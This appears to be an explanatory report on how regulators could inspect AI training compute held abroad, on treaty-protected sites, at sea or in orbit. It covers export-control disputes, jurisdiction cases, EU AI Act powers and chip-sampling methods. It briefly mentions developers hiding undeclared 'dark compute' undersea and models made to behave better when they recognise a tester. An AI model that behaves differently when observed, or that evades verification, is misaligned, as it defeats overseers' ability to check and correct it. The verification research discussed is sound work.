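# Inspecting AI systems that regulators cannot physically reach

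## What inspectors need to reach, and how AI computers end up out of reach

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes need to find out what someone did with a particular set of computers. Companies build and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips in data centers, and most inspection powers are designed for buildings that officials can enter. In an inspection, an authority examines a site, its equipment or its records under a legal power or an agreement. An audit is a structured assessment against stated criteria, often done by a private firm and often without entering the data center. Both become harder when the chips are in another country, on a treaty-protected site, at sea or in orbit.

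A state's power to search and seize normally stops at its own border unless another state consents, so American officials could not settle a 2026 dispute over servers in Thailand by inspecting them on their own authority. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, said that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The United States requires a license to export those chips to China. Moonshot had unveiled a very large new model, Kimi K3, the Friday before. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded".

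In November an outside group found evidence of which chips were used for Moonshot's K3 without visiting a site. Moonshot had published K3's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs searched them for traces of the random values from which training had started. Those values depend on a seed number and on the layout of the chip that generated them. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout across the models it studied, and K3 matched the GB200 or GB300. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the chip that generated the starting values, but that the same kind of chip did the training is an inference. The group says its findings do not establish where the chips were,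 how Moonshot got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules.

Two days earlier, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) had relayed a Bloomberg report about a deal for 32 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, these servers are very unlikely to have trained K3. At the usual eight chips per server, they hold 256 chips, while K3's final training run used an estimated 2,000 to 3,000. The fingerprint method can also distinguish a B300 from a GB300. The only support for the claim about Thailand is still Kratsios's statement.

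### Training runs, chips and FLOP

Training is the long computation that produces a model. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that become the weights) after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Developers do both on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications at once.

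A data center is a building that supplies such chips with power, cooling and network connections. The processing power it provides is called compute, and the company that operates the data center and supplies its compute is a compute provider. A provider may also develop AI itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts firms that mainly supply themselves, such as Meta, as providers too, so that a company cannot escape oversight by calling its usage internal.

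One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four to work out the correction. To get from C to a number of chips, one divides by what a single chip can do in the time available:

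chips ≈ C ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × duration)

Unemployment Labs assumed 35% of peak speed and a run of two to three months for K3, and gave a range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips around its best estimate. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose developer disclosed 2,048. The formula can also be used to calculate computation from a chip count, which is why overseers care about counting hardware. If 2,500 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second for 75 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows the chips and the dates can therefore calculate an upper limit on the computation used in any run that took place there.

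Chips also appeal to overseers because they are physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes it easier to place controls on chips than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. How far this helps depends partly on whether a large training run needs one large site. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large systems required chips in the same place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that developers will be able to spread a run over several data centers with little disadvantage, in which case overseers would need to watch small sites too.

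### Six things an overseer may want

Research on checking AI agreements distinguishes the verifier, which checks a claim about a computer, from the operator, which runs the computer and makes the claim. (Much of this literature calls the operator the "Prover".) Depending on the claim, the verifier may need to reach different things in quite different places.

| What the verifier seeks | Where it sits | Can someone send it? |
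|---|---|---|
| The chips | Racks in the data center | No, short of dismantling the site; readings and signed messages from them can travel |
| The building, with its power, cooling and cabling | Fixed to the ground, in most cases | No; some signs show from outside |
| The operator's staff | On site, at headquarters, at home | Partly; interviews can take place by video |
| Logs and billing records | Computers of the provider and of its customer, perhaps in different countries | Yes, as copies |
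| The model's weights | Storage in the data center, with copies anywhere | Yes, but the owner fears theft |
| The model's behavior | Wherever the model runs | Questions and answers travel through a remote interface |

Inspectors strictly need to be on site only for the chips and the building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that power draw, heat and network bandwidth give some clues from outside to what a data center is doing. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn of a large leap from locating a data center to determining how its operator uses it. Even an inspector walking the aisles would need help to tell, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

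Staff know things that inspectors cannot learn from the hardware. Baker and colleagues list interviews and whistleblower programs among the methods that need little new technology. They caution that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because whistleblower programs depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie.

Records are the easiest thing to send. Providers already keep billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, and Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish training from large-scale inference and to calculate how much compute was used. These records would not show what data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Checking either requires the customer's code and data. When a developer rents its chips, the company that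 runs the data center may not know what the program was for.

Weights can be sent over a network, and K3 shows how much an analyst can learn from them remotely. But Moonshot had chosen to publish K3's weights. Giving an outsider weights that a developer keeps private creates a risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) mentions catastrophic misuse and threats to national security, and raises these concerns even about a company's own auditors, who under professional standards should have unrestricted access to data, records, systems, property and personnel.

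Outside investigators usually start with little access to an AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access covers the logs and settings of a deployed model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and visible behavior, and is what a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has. Deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside evaluators of leading models also depended on the developer's discretion, and often had access only through a remote interface.

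That interface would have been of little use in the Thai case, because the suspicion about Moonshot is entirely about training history, which a model's answers do not reveal. Baker and colleagues give this as one of three reasons why testing public products falls short. The other two are that the tests miss systems the developer never made public, and that a dishonest developer may recognize the tester and make the model behave better.

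The items in the table that are easy to send to a verifier are mostly ones the operator can edit or select first. A hall full of chips is much harder to fake, but a verifier has to go there to see it.

### Four ways of being out of reach

Location in a foreign country is by far the most common reason AI computers end up out of inspectors' reach. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese owner of TikTok planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The provider, Aolani Cloud, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and says that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. An American regulator investigating that cluster would have to deal with a building in Malaysia, a parent company in the Cayman Islands and a customer in China. Such arrangements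 are not unusual. According to Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, the two companies were among those that leased capacity from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia in 2025, and they technically complied with the export rules of the time.

An agreement can also close a site, even to the authorities of the country it stands in. For example, the host country's police may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent. States can extend similar protection to computers, as in the 2017 treaty that covers Estonia's government data center in Luxembourg. Even agreements meant to open data centers to inspection may limit access to some of them. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for in-person inspections at declared chip clusters, but allows more sensitive facilities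 to rely on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

On the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction, a ship normally answers only to the state whose flag it flies. Writers on AI treaties have worried more about the seabed as a hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state might sink "dark compute", meaning undeclared facilities, to evade limits on AI development. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale of frontier training, and when it was written nobody had seriously investigated whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal such a cluster. A hidden cluster may still be within inspectors' reach, however. If it sits on the seabed a few kilometers off a state's coast, it lies in that state's territorial waters, and the authorities can send a boat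 once they know where to look.

Orbit reverses this. An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and sell or use their computing power. Satellites are hard to hide, but no inspector can board one. The state that lists a space object on its register, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it. That state's regulator could therefore have full authority over an orbital data center without ever having physical access to it.

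### Physical distance and legal distance

Physical distance is a poor guide to whether inspectors can get access. They may be legally barred from an embassy's server room a short walk from their ministry, yet be allowed into a data center on another continent every week because its owner agreed to this in a contract. Their legal access can also change while the chips stay in the same place.

On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule that aims to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries (BIS, 2026). The agency had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations, because it ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes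 that advice to show how far the agency has moved. The new rule requires a license for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, and it took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same day, The Information reported that Moonshot had walked away from a contract to rent advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). If the report is right, the US rule may have changed how an Indonesian data center is used without any American entering it.

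The rule's new reach may not last, because the agency's authority for it is open to doubt. WilmerHale observes that the agency had campaigned for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule also works through the chip supplier and does not let American inspectors into the data center. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A data center that does provide the information may still give false answers.

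If Thailand agreed to an inspection of the servers Kratsios described, the parties would have to settle who may demand access: the Thai authorities alone, American officials as their guests, or the company that supplied the chips. Inspectors would need to arrive quickly, because the suspected run lasted perhaps three months and the customer could delete its files and hand back the machines at any time. They would also have to establish whether the servers and logs they found were the ones that were there during the run. If Thailand refused, regulators would have to work out what, if anything, could replace the visit.

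## Which authority can enter a site or demand its records

Under international law, a state may often regulate what people do abroad, but its enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry out acts such as searches and seizures, normally ends at its border. The United States can therefore fine a chip supplier for breaking American export rules in Thailand if the supplier has assets within American reach. But American agents who entered a Thai data center to check compliance without Thailand's permission would violate Thai sovereignty, even if the export rules were valid.

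The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927, in a case about a collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. It allowed Turkey to try the French officer on watch, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The distinction makes sense because a foreign search, unlike a foreign rule, deprives the host state of control over what happens on its soil.

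*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two grounds on which states claim authority over data centers. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct on its territory or conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The host country, the operator's home country and the country whose users' data is held there may therefore all claim authority over the same data center, but normally only the host can send officers in.

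Investigators who search foreign computers over a network still face the problem of jurisdiction. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed and used them to download files from computers in Russia. An American court admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Under a narrow exception in the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an investigator in one member state may open data stored in another if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily, but an operator that wants to hide something will not agree.

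Authorities therefore usually look for a company on their own territory that can fetch the records, and order it to do so.

### Microsoft's Dublin server and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were stored on a server in Dublin. The government argued that nobody had to search anything in Ireland, because a Microsoft employee in the United States could retrieve the messages. Microsoft replied that the seizure would take place in Dublin, wherever the employee was, and that American prosecutors should ask the Irish government for help.

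A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, finding no sign that Congress had meant warrants under the 1986 Stored Communications Act to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress settled the question the next month with the CLOUD Act, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to hand over the contents of a customer's files and records about the customer if they are within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The Act covers companies that offer communications services or remote storage and processing to the public. A business that rents out AI chips seems to fit the second description. A developer that uses only its own chips does not, although a court can order it to produce its own records under older rules that also depend on control.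 The Act does not require providers to break encryption, so if only the customer holds the keys to a model's weights, investigators may receive a file they cannot read.

The result of this test depends mostly on whether the company controls the records. An American parent company can usually obtain the records of a wholly owned subsidiary, so storing them with the subsidiary abroad does little to keep them from investigators. Investigators have a harder time when they can reach only a small local subsidiary and the records belong to its foreign parent.

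Foreign secrecy laws give a provider some grounds to object to an order for records, but they rarely let it refuse. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask a court to cancel or change an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a special agreement with Washington, such as Britain or Australia. In other cases, American judges weigh the competing national interests. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), a newsletter commentary, traces this approach to the 1987 *Aérospatiale* decision, a civil case over an air crash in Iowa. French law set criminal penalties for sending certain documents abroad, but the Supreme Court held that American courts could still order their production. Geopolitechs notes that courts have mostly favored disclosure. In the 1980s, the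 Bank of Nova Scotia cited Caribbean bank secrecy laws to a grand jury and was fined more than $1.8 million for its delay in producing the records.

Under EU data protection law, a foreign order for personal data in principle takes effect only if it is based on an international agreement. Personal data may be a small part of what an AI inspector wants, but the EU's Data Act has a similar safeguard for other data that cloud providers hold in the Union, which could include training logs. A cloud company that receives an American order for data on a server in Frankfurt may therefore be unable to comply with both American and EU law.

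### Requests between governments

Microsoft recommended requesting the material under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Prosecutors send such a request through their justice ministry to a designated office in the other country. If that office accepts the request, it asks a local court for whatever order local law allows. Local officers carry out the order, and the material goes back through the same channel. The process is often slow.

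The company receives an order from its own local court, so it does not have to choose between two governments. The conflict is instead between the governments themselves, and the requested state can refuse. Treaties commonly allow refusal when a request would harm the state's sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and a state that regards AI chips as a strategic asset could easily cite such an interest. China's data security law goes further and forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

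Treaty requests have an advantage over the CLOUD Act for inspecting AI systems because local police can enter the building. They can seize servers, photograph racks and question staff, sometimes with the foreign investigators present as guests. The United States has had such a treaty with Thailand since the 1990s. If American prosecutors suspected a criminal violation of export law in the Moonshot case, they could ask Thailand to search the site.

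### Direct orders inside the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, removes the other government from most of this process. A judicial authority in one member state can send a European Production Order straight to a service provider's designated office or legal representative in another. Companies from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in the EU if they offer covered services there. The order applies wherever the data is stored, so a French judge can order an American cloud company's representative in Ireland to produce data from a server in Virginia.

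The order can cover subscriber details, traffic data (records of when and how someone used a service) and content. For content and most traffic data, the offense must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and a judge or court must issue or approve the order. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users only if storage is a defining part of the service. Ordinary cloud storage qualifies, but it is less clear whether renting out AI chips alone does, since customers mainly pay for computation and may keep their data elsewhere.

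A provider that believes the law of a non-EU country forbids disclosure can file a reasoned objection to an order, but not merely because the data is stored in that country. If the issuing authority still wants the data, a court in that authority's member state decides whether the order stands, weighing factors including the foreign law's purpose and the penalties the provider would face.

### Criminal evidence and routine inspections

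None of these tools automatically helps a regulator that wants to make a routine visit and suspects nobody of a crime. The e-Evidence Regulation applies to criminal proceedings and the enforcement of certain sentences. The CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is stored, but it keeps the older conditions for obtaining that data, and the contents of a customer's account generally require a warrant based on probable cause of a crime.

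An American agency with its own subpoena power can demand basic subscriber information from a provider without a judge's warrant, including the customer's name, how it pays, which type of service it uses, and the times and lengths of its sessions. These details might show who rented a cluster and for how long, but not what they trained. The 2003 agreement on legal assistance between the EU and the United States also helps administrative agencies, but only if they are investigating with a view to prosecution or referral to prosecutors.

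Much AI regulation relies on administrative fines, so a company that files an incomplete report on a model may have committed no crime. Its regulator needs a statute that lets it demand records itself, and courts willing to apply that power to records abroad.

### Nuctech and the mailboxes in China

The most developed European test of such a power involves Nuctech, a Chinese company that sells baggage scanners and other security equipment to airports and ports. The European Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies were giving Nuctech an unfair advantage and investigated it under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law on subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in the EU.

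European Commission inspectors visited Nuctech's premises in Poland and the Netherlands from April 23 to 26, 2024, and asked for the contents of several employees' mailboxes. According to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the companies answered that the employees were Chinese citizens whose mail was stored on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told the companies to preserve the mailboxes and did not withdraw its demand. In May, the companies sued to annul the inspection decision and the later requests, and asked the court to suspend both in the meantime.

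The Commission directed its demands at Nuctech's two European subsidiaries, which it could visit and fine, rather than at the parent in China. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) explains that the Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets inspectors examine business records on any medium and obtain information accessible to the entity under inspection. The dispute is over what "accessible" means. If an employee in Rotterdam can open a mailbox on her laptop, the Commission regards its contents as accessible in Rotterdam.

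The president of the General Court refused the suspension in August 2024. He reasoned that EU law can apply to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union, and that the Commission must be able to ask companies abroad for information in such cases. Otherwise, companies in the EU could defeat an investigation by storing their data elsewhere. He also noted that the subsidiaries had never explained why they could not open the mailboxes from their own computers.

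The president also rejected Nuctech's secrecy argument. The subsidiaries cited Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets, and said that the group faced EU penalties if it refused and possible criminal penalties in China if it complied. The president found that they had shown neither that the Chinese criminal provisions covered these mailboxes nor that they had asked China for permission to transfer them. He held that, in any case, the validity of the Commission's decision depended on EU law, not Chinese law.

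The president decided only whether to suspend the inspection and expressly left the outcome of the main case open, so the title of Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) makes the order sound more final than it was. The vice-president of the Court of Justice rejected the subsidiaries' appeal in March 2025, mainly because they had not proved that compliance would cause serious and irreparable harm. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026 but had not yet ruled when Simmons & Simmons reported on it on June 15. *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech told the hearing it had handed over digital information "under duress". The judges asked whether the company's own choice of computer system might undermine enforcement.

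A month later, on May 15, China's justice ministry declared the Commission's cross-border measures unlawful and forbade any organization or individual to carry them out or assist with them. AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* reports that this was the first use of regulations introduced in April. The Commission called its requests "standard measures". Nuctech, which previously had to persuade European judges that Chinese law prevented disclosure, can now point to a direct order from its government.

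That order may not help Nuctech much in Europe. According to Geopolitechs, when evidence is missing in a subsidy or trade case, the Commission uses whatever information it can find and may draw the conclusion least favorable to the company. In a 2017 steel case, Chinese state banks withheld their loan files, and the Commission treated the loans as illegal subsidies. This method suits subsidy cases better than AI cases. An investigator who lacks a loan file can compare the interest rate with a market rate, but there is no comparable benchmark for a missing training log. If officials assume that a developer trained a dangerous model, they still do not know where the model is or what it can do.

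Companies can also respond to the Nuctech reasoning by limiting what their local offices can reach. Skadden points out that the ruling relied on the lack of evidence that the subsidiaries could not get at the data. An AI developer could withhold logins to its training systems from its European sales office and be able to prove it. The Commission would then have to address the foreign parent. European judges have so far been receptive to this approach, but British judges have been less so. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its document-production power against KBR, an American company with no business of its own in Britain, even though officials had served the notice on one of its executives in London.

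### What the EU AI Act allows the Commission to demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission its own powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. A "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the company that runs the data center.

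| Provision | What the Commission may do | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information needed to assess compliance | Provider of the model |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, with technical access that can include source code | Provider of the model |
| Article 93 | Request steps to comply, measures against a serious systemic risk, or the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | Provider of the model |
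| Article 75a, added in 2026 | Use the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspection | Companies responsible for certain AI systems |

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before it conducts an evaluation. It must also have found the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient, or be investigating a systemic risk at EU level. Its request for access must state the legal basis, reasons and deadline.

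Once those conditions hold, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation lists source code, model weights, internal access and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot watch the test and adjust to it.

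Neither text gives officials a right to enter premises. "Access to the infrastructure" could in principle mean a visit, but a provider might well satisfy it with a remote login. It also refers to the machines that host the model, which may not be the ones that trained it. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, competition rules and Digital Services Act (its law on online platforms) all include a power of entry, so the absence of one from Articles 91 to 93 looks deliberate.

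The AI Office can now carry out on-site inspections, but only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced this power. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* shows that the Office receives all the powers of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on sale are lawful. Under general EU product law, these powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they cover systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines.

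Inspectors could therefore visit a company about a chatbot it makes from its own model. It is unclear how far they could use that visit to examine the model's training, though the same engineers and records may be involved. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions to the Office's exclusive competence, including systems for law enforcement and border management. A developer that sells access to its model but makes no product from it seems to fall outside this inspection power.

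The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the Union (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most providers from elsewhere must appoint a representative in the Union, to whom the Commission can send its requests. If a provider refuses access or gives false information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market may be a greater threat than the fine. But Commission officials would still need American consent to physically inspect a training cluster in Texas.

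The data center company is harder to reach because Articles 91 to 93 do not address it unless it also provides the model. When a developer rents chips from a data center company, the Commission can order the developer to grant access to the hosting infrastructure, but the developer can give only the access its contract allows. Separate companies can therefore hold the two most useful sets of records for checking a training run, and the Act reaches only the developer, which has the experiment logs, and not the data center company, which has the usage and billing data.

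The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The AI Office's added powers over AI systems began to apply the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the implementing regulation took effect on August 10. No decision demanding access to a model or restricting one appears to be public so far. The Commission may have sent requests for information without announcing them, so its activity is hard to judge from public decisions alone. Simmons & Simmons expect the final Nuctech judgment to affect remote investigations in other fields, including AI law.

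### The nationality of the company that runs the data center

Orders to companies reach further than searches, so it matters which country can give orders to the companies that run the world's data centers. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure this for sites outside the United States. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers or supercomputers, then checked the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of investment.

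American companies operated 18% of these projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. The American projects included many of the most expensive ones. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share rose to 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects by number and 5% by value.

A government can have some authority over a data center outside its territory if a company from its country runs it. If Microsoft runs a data center in Malaysia, Malaysian officials can enter it under Malaysian law, and an American court can order Microsoft to produce records from it. The American government could also require Microsoft to refuse certain customers there or to report large training runs, but its officials could not enter. Other governments can use this kind of authority too. China, for example,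 has laws that oblige its companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. A country that builds data centers at home to escape foreign control may not escape it if it hires a foreign company to run them.

Richardson and colleagues add the sites on American soil to estimate total American reach. They take from Synergy Research Group a figure of 54% for the share of world capacity in the United States, and calculate:

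0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the American government could have some legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. The researchers call it a rough first approximation, and several factors could change it substantially. Synergy's figure is based on a count of hyperscale (very large) data centers, not all computers. Investment value is an imperfect measure of chips because land costs, labor costs and bulk discounts differ between countries. Public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, which probably inflates the estimated American share.

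A larger gap in the data could instead make the estimated American share too low. The team could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value, partly because planned projects often have not named one, and the calculation treats all of this as non-American. If American companies operated every one of these projects, their share outside the United States would be 84% instead of 48%. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75%.

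The companies the study calls "operators" also differ widely in how much they can see of what happens on the chips. The study counts firms that run a building as well as firms that sell cloud services. Its starting list includes Equinix, whose main business is leasing space and power to customers who bring their own machines. Such a company can say who rents a hall and how much electricity they use, but perhaps little more. The data also stop before large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached customers, so the study predates the clusters in the Moonshot and ByteDance cases.

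The ByteDance cluster in Malaysia shows how a company can avoid American jurisdiction based on nationality. An American regulator could not treat either the Chinese customer or the Cayman Islands parent of the provider, Aolani Cloud, as a US national. The regulator would have to rely on authority over the chip supplier, or over whatever business Aolani or its owners do in America.

### Data embassies

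The host state normally has the strongest powers over a site, but it sometimes agrees not to use them. A data embassy, for example, is a set of computers that the host country has agreed to shield for another country. Estonia runs most of its public services online and fears losing its data in an invasion or a cyberattack, so it keeps backup copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty between the two countries, the first of its kind. The treaty makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter, and it protects the data from seizure.

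Estonia's data embassy borrows from the law on embassies, though it is a server room and not a diplomatic mission. Like an ordinary embassy, it remains part of the host country's territory, even though A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes data embassies as facilities "under the legal jurisdiction of other nations". The host gives up only the right to enforce its law inside. A regulator in the host country therefore needs permission from an authority in another country to inspect the site, even if its own officers are nearby.

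Estonia's server room holds government backups and is not suited to training a large AI model. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed something much bigger, a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and private companies place computers in the kingdom under foreign law. The draft would allow three arrangements. In the first, a foreign government runs a data center for its own use, with immunities set by a treaty. In the second, a private operator runs the site under a treaty that applies the foreign country's law. In the third, a service provider hosts customers' data under the law of a country that the Saudi government has designated, and Saudi courts help carry out orders from that country's courts.

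Some legal arrangements would let an AI developer train in Saudi Arabia under American or Chinese law, for example. The effect on oversight would depend largely on clauses that the two governments negotiate and may not publish. If the agreement let in the foreign country's inspectors, they could gain access they would never have to an ordinary Saudi data center. If it barred Saudi officials and made no provision for anyone else, nobody outside the company and its home government could check the site.

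### Computers at sea

With few exceptions, a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a foreign warship board a vessel on suspicion of piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, or if it seems to have no nationality. Training an AI model is not one of these grounds, so a navy that suspected a floating data center of breaking an AI agreement would need the flag state's consent to board.

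Which state can inspect a data center ship depends largely on where it is and whether it counts as a vessel. Local authorities can usually board a ship in port. If the operator instead fixes its computers to a platform in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the convention gives that state jurisdiction over the structure. A ship could avoid both forms of control by staying far out at sea, but it would still need power, spare parts and a fast connection to land, and some state could question the company supplying each.

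Flag states also differ in how much they can do with their authority. Shipowners may register in countries they have little other connection to, and a maritime administration that usually checks hulls and lifeboats may have nobody who can examine AI chips, though it can authorize others to help. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register a large part of the world's merchant fleet, have agreements with the United States on boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Governments could sign similar agreements for AI computers. Until they do, the operator's home country may be able to demand the ship's records, but only the flag state can authorize an inspection on board while the ship stays on the high seas.

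## What an on-site inspection of a data center can establish

A careful on-site inspection can give good evidence of what hardware is in a data center, but much weaker evidence of what that hardware has computed. No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centers, so the best guides to how one would work are American export checks and several research proposals. In these, the operator first declares what it has. Inspectors then choose a sample of chips, identify them, examine the wiring, interview staff and install monitoring equipment.

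### Declaring the site

Before a visit, the operator tells the inspectors what to expect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should request, including the export license, the buyer's statement of intended use, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors.

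Inspectors need a declared inventory to compare with what they find in the hall, although a declaration proves nothing by itself. American officials often lack such an inventory. License applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centers with a special BIS authorization must keep such logs and report twice a year. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require each state to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, giving its location, serial numbers and internal connections, and to update the register at least every 90 days.

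Inspectors can sometimes find signs of a violation without a precise list of chips. Avellar and Grunewald think a violation is likely if inspectors expect a very large number of chips but find a building too small to hold them.

The greater weakness is that a declaration leads inspectors only to declared sites. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, relied heavily on routine checks of individual facilities, and this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar gap for AI, in which governments would probably know about large clusters but a violator could develop new methods in small, secret data centers. To address the risk of undeclared sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,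 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward and relying less on searches for hidden buildings.

### Choosing which chips to check

Examining every chip in a large data center would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors check n of them. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that all n checks miss the gap is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. This gives

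chance of finding at least one gap ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

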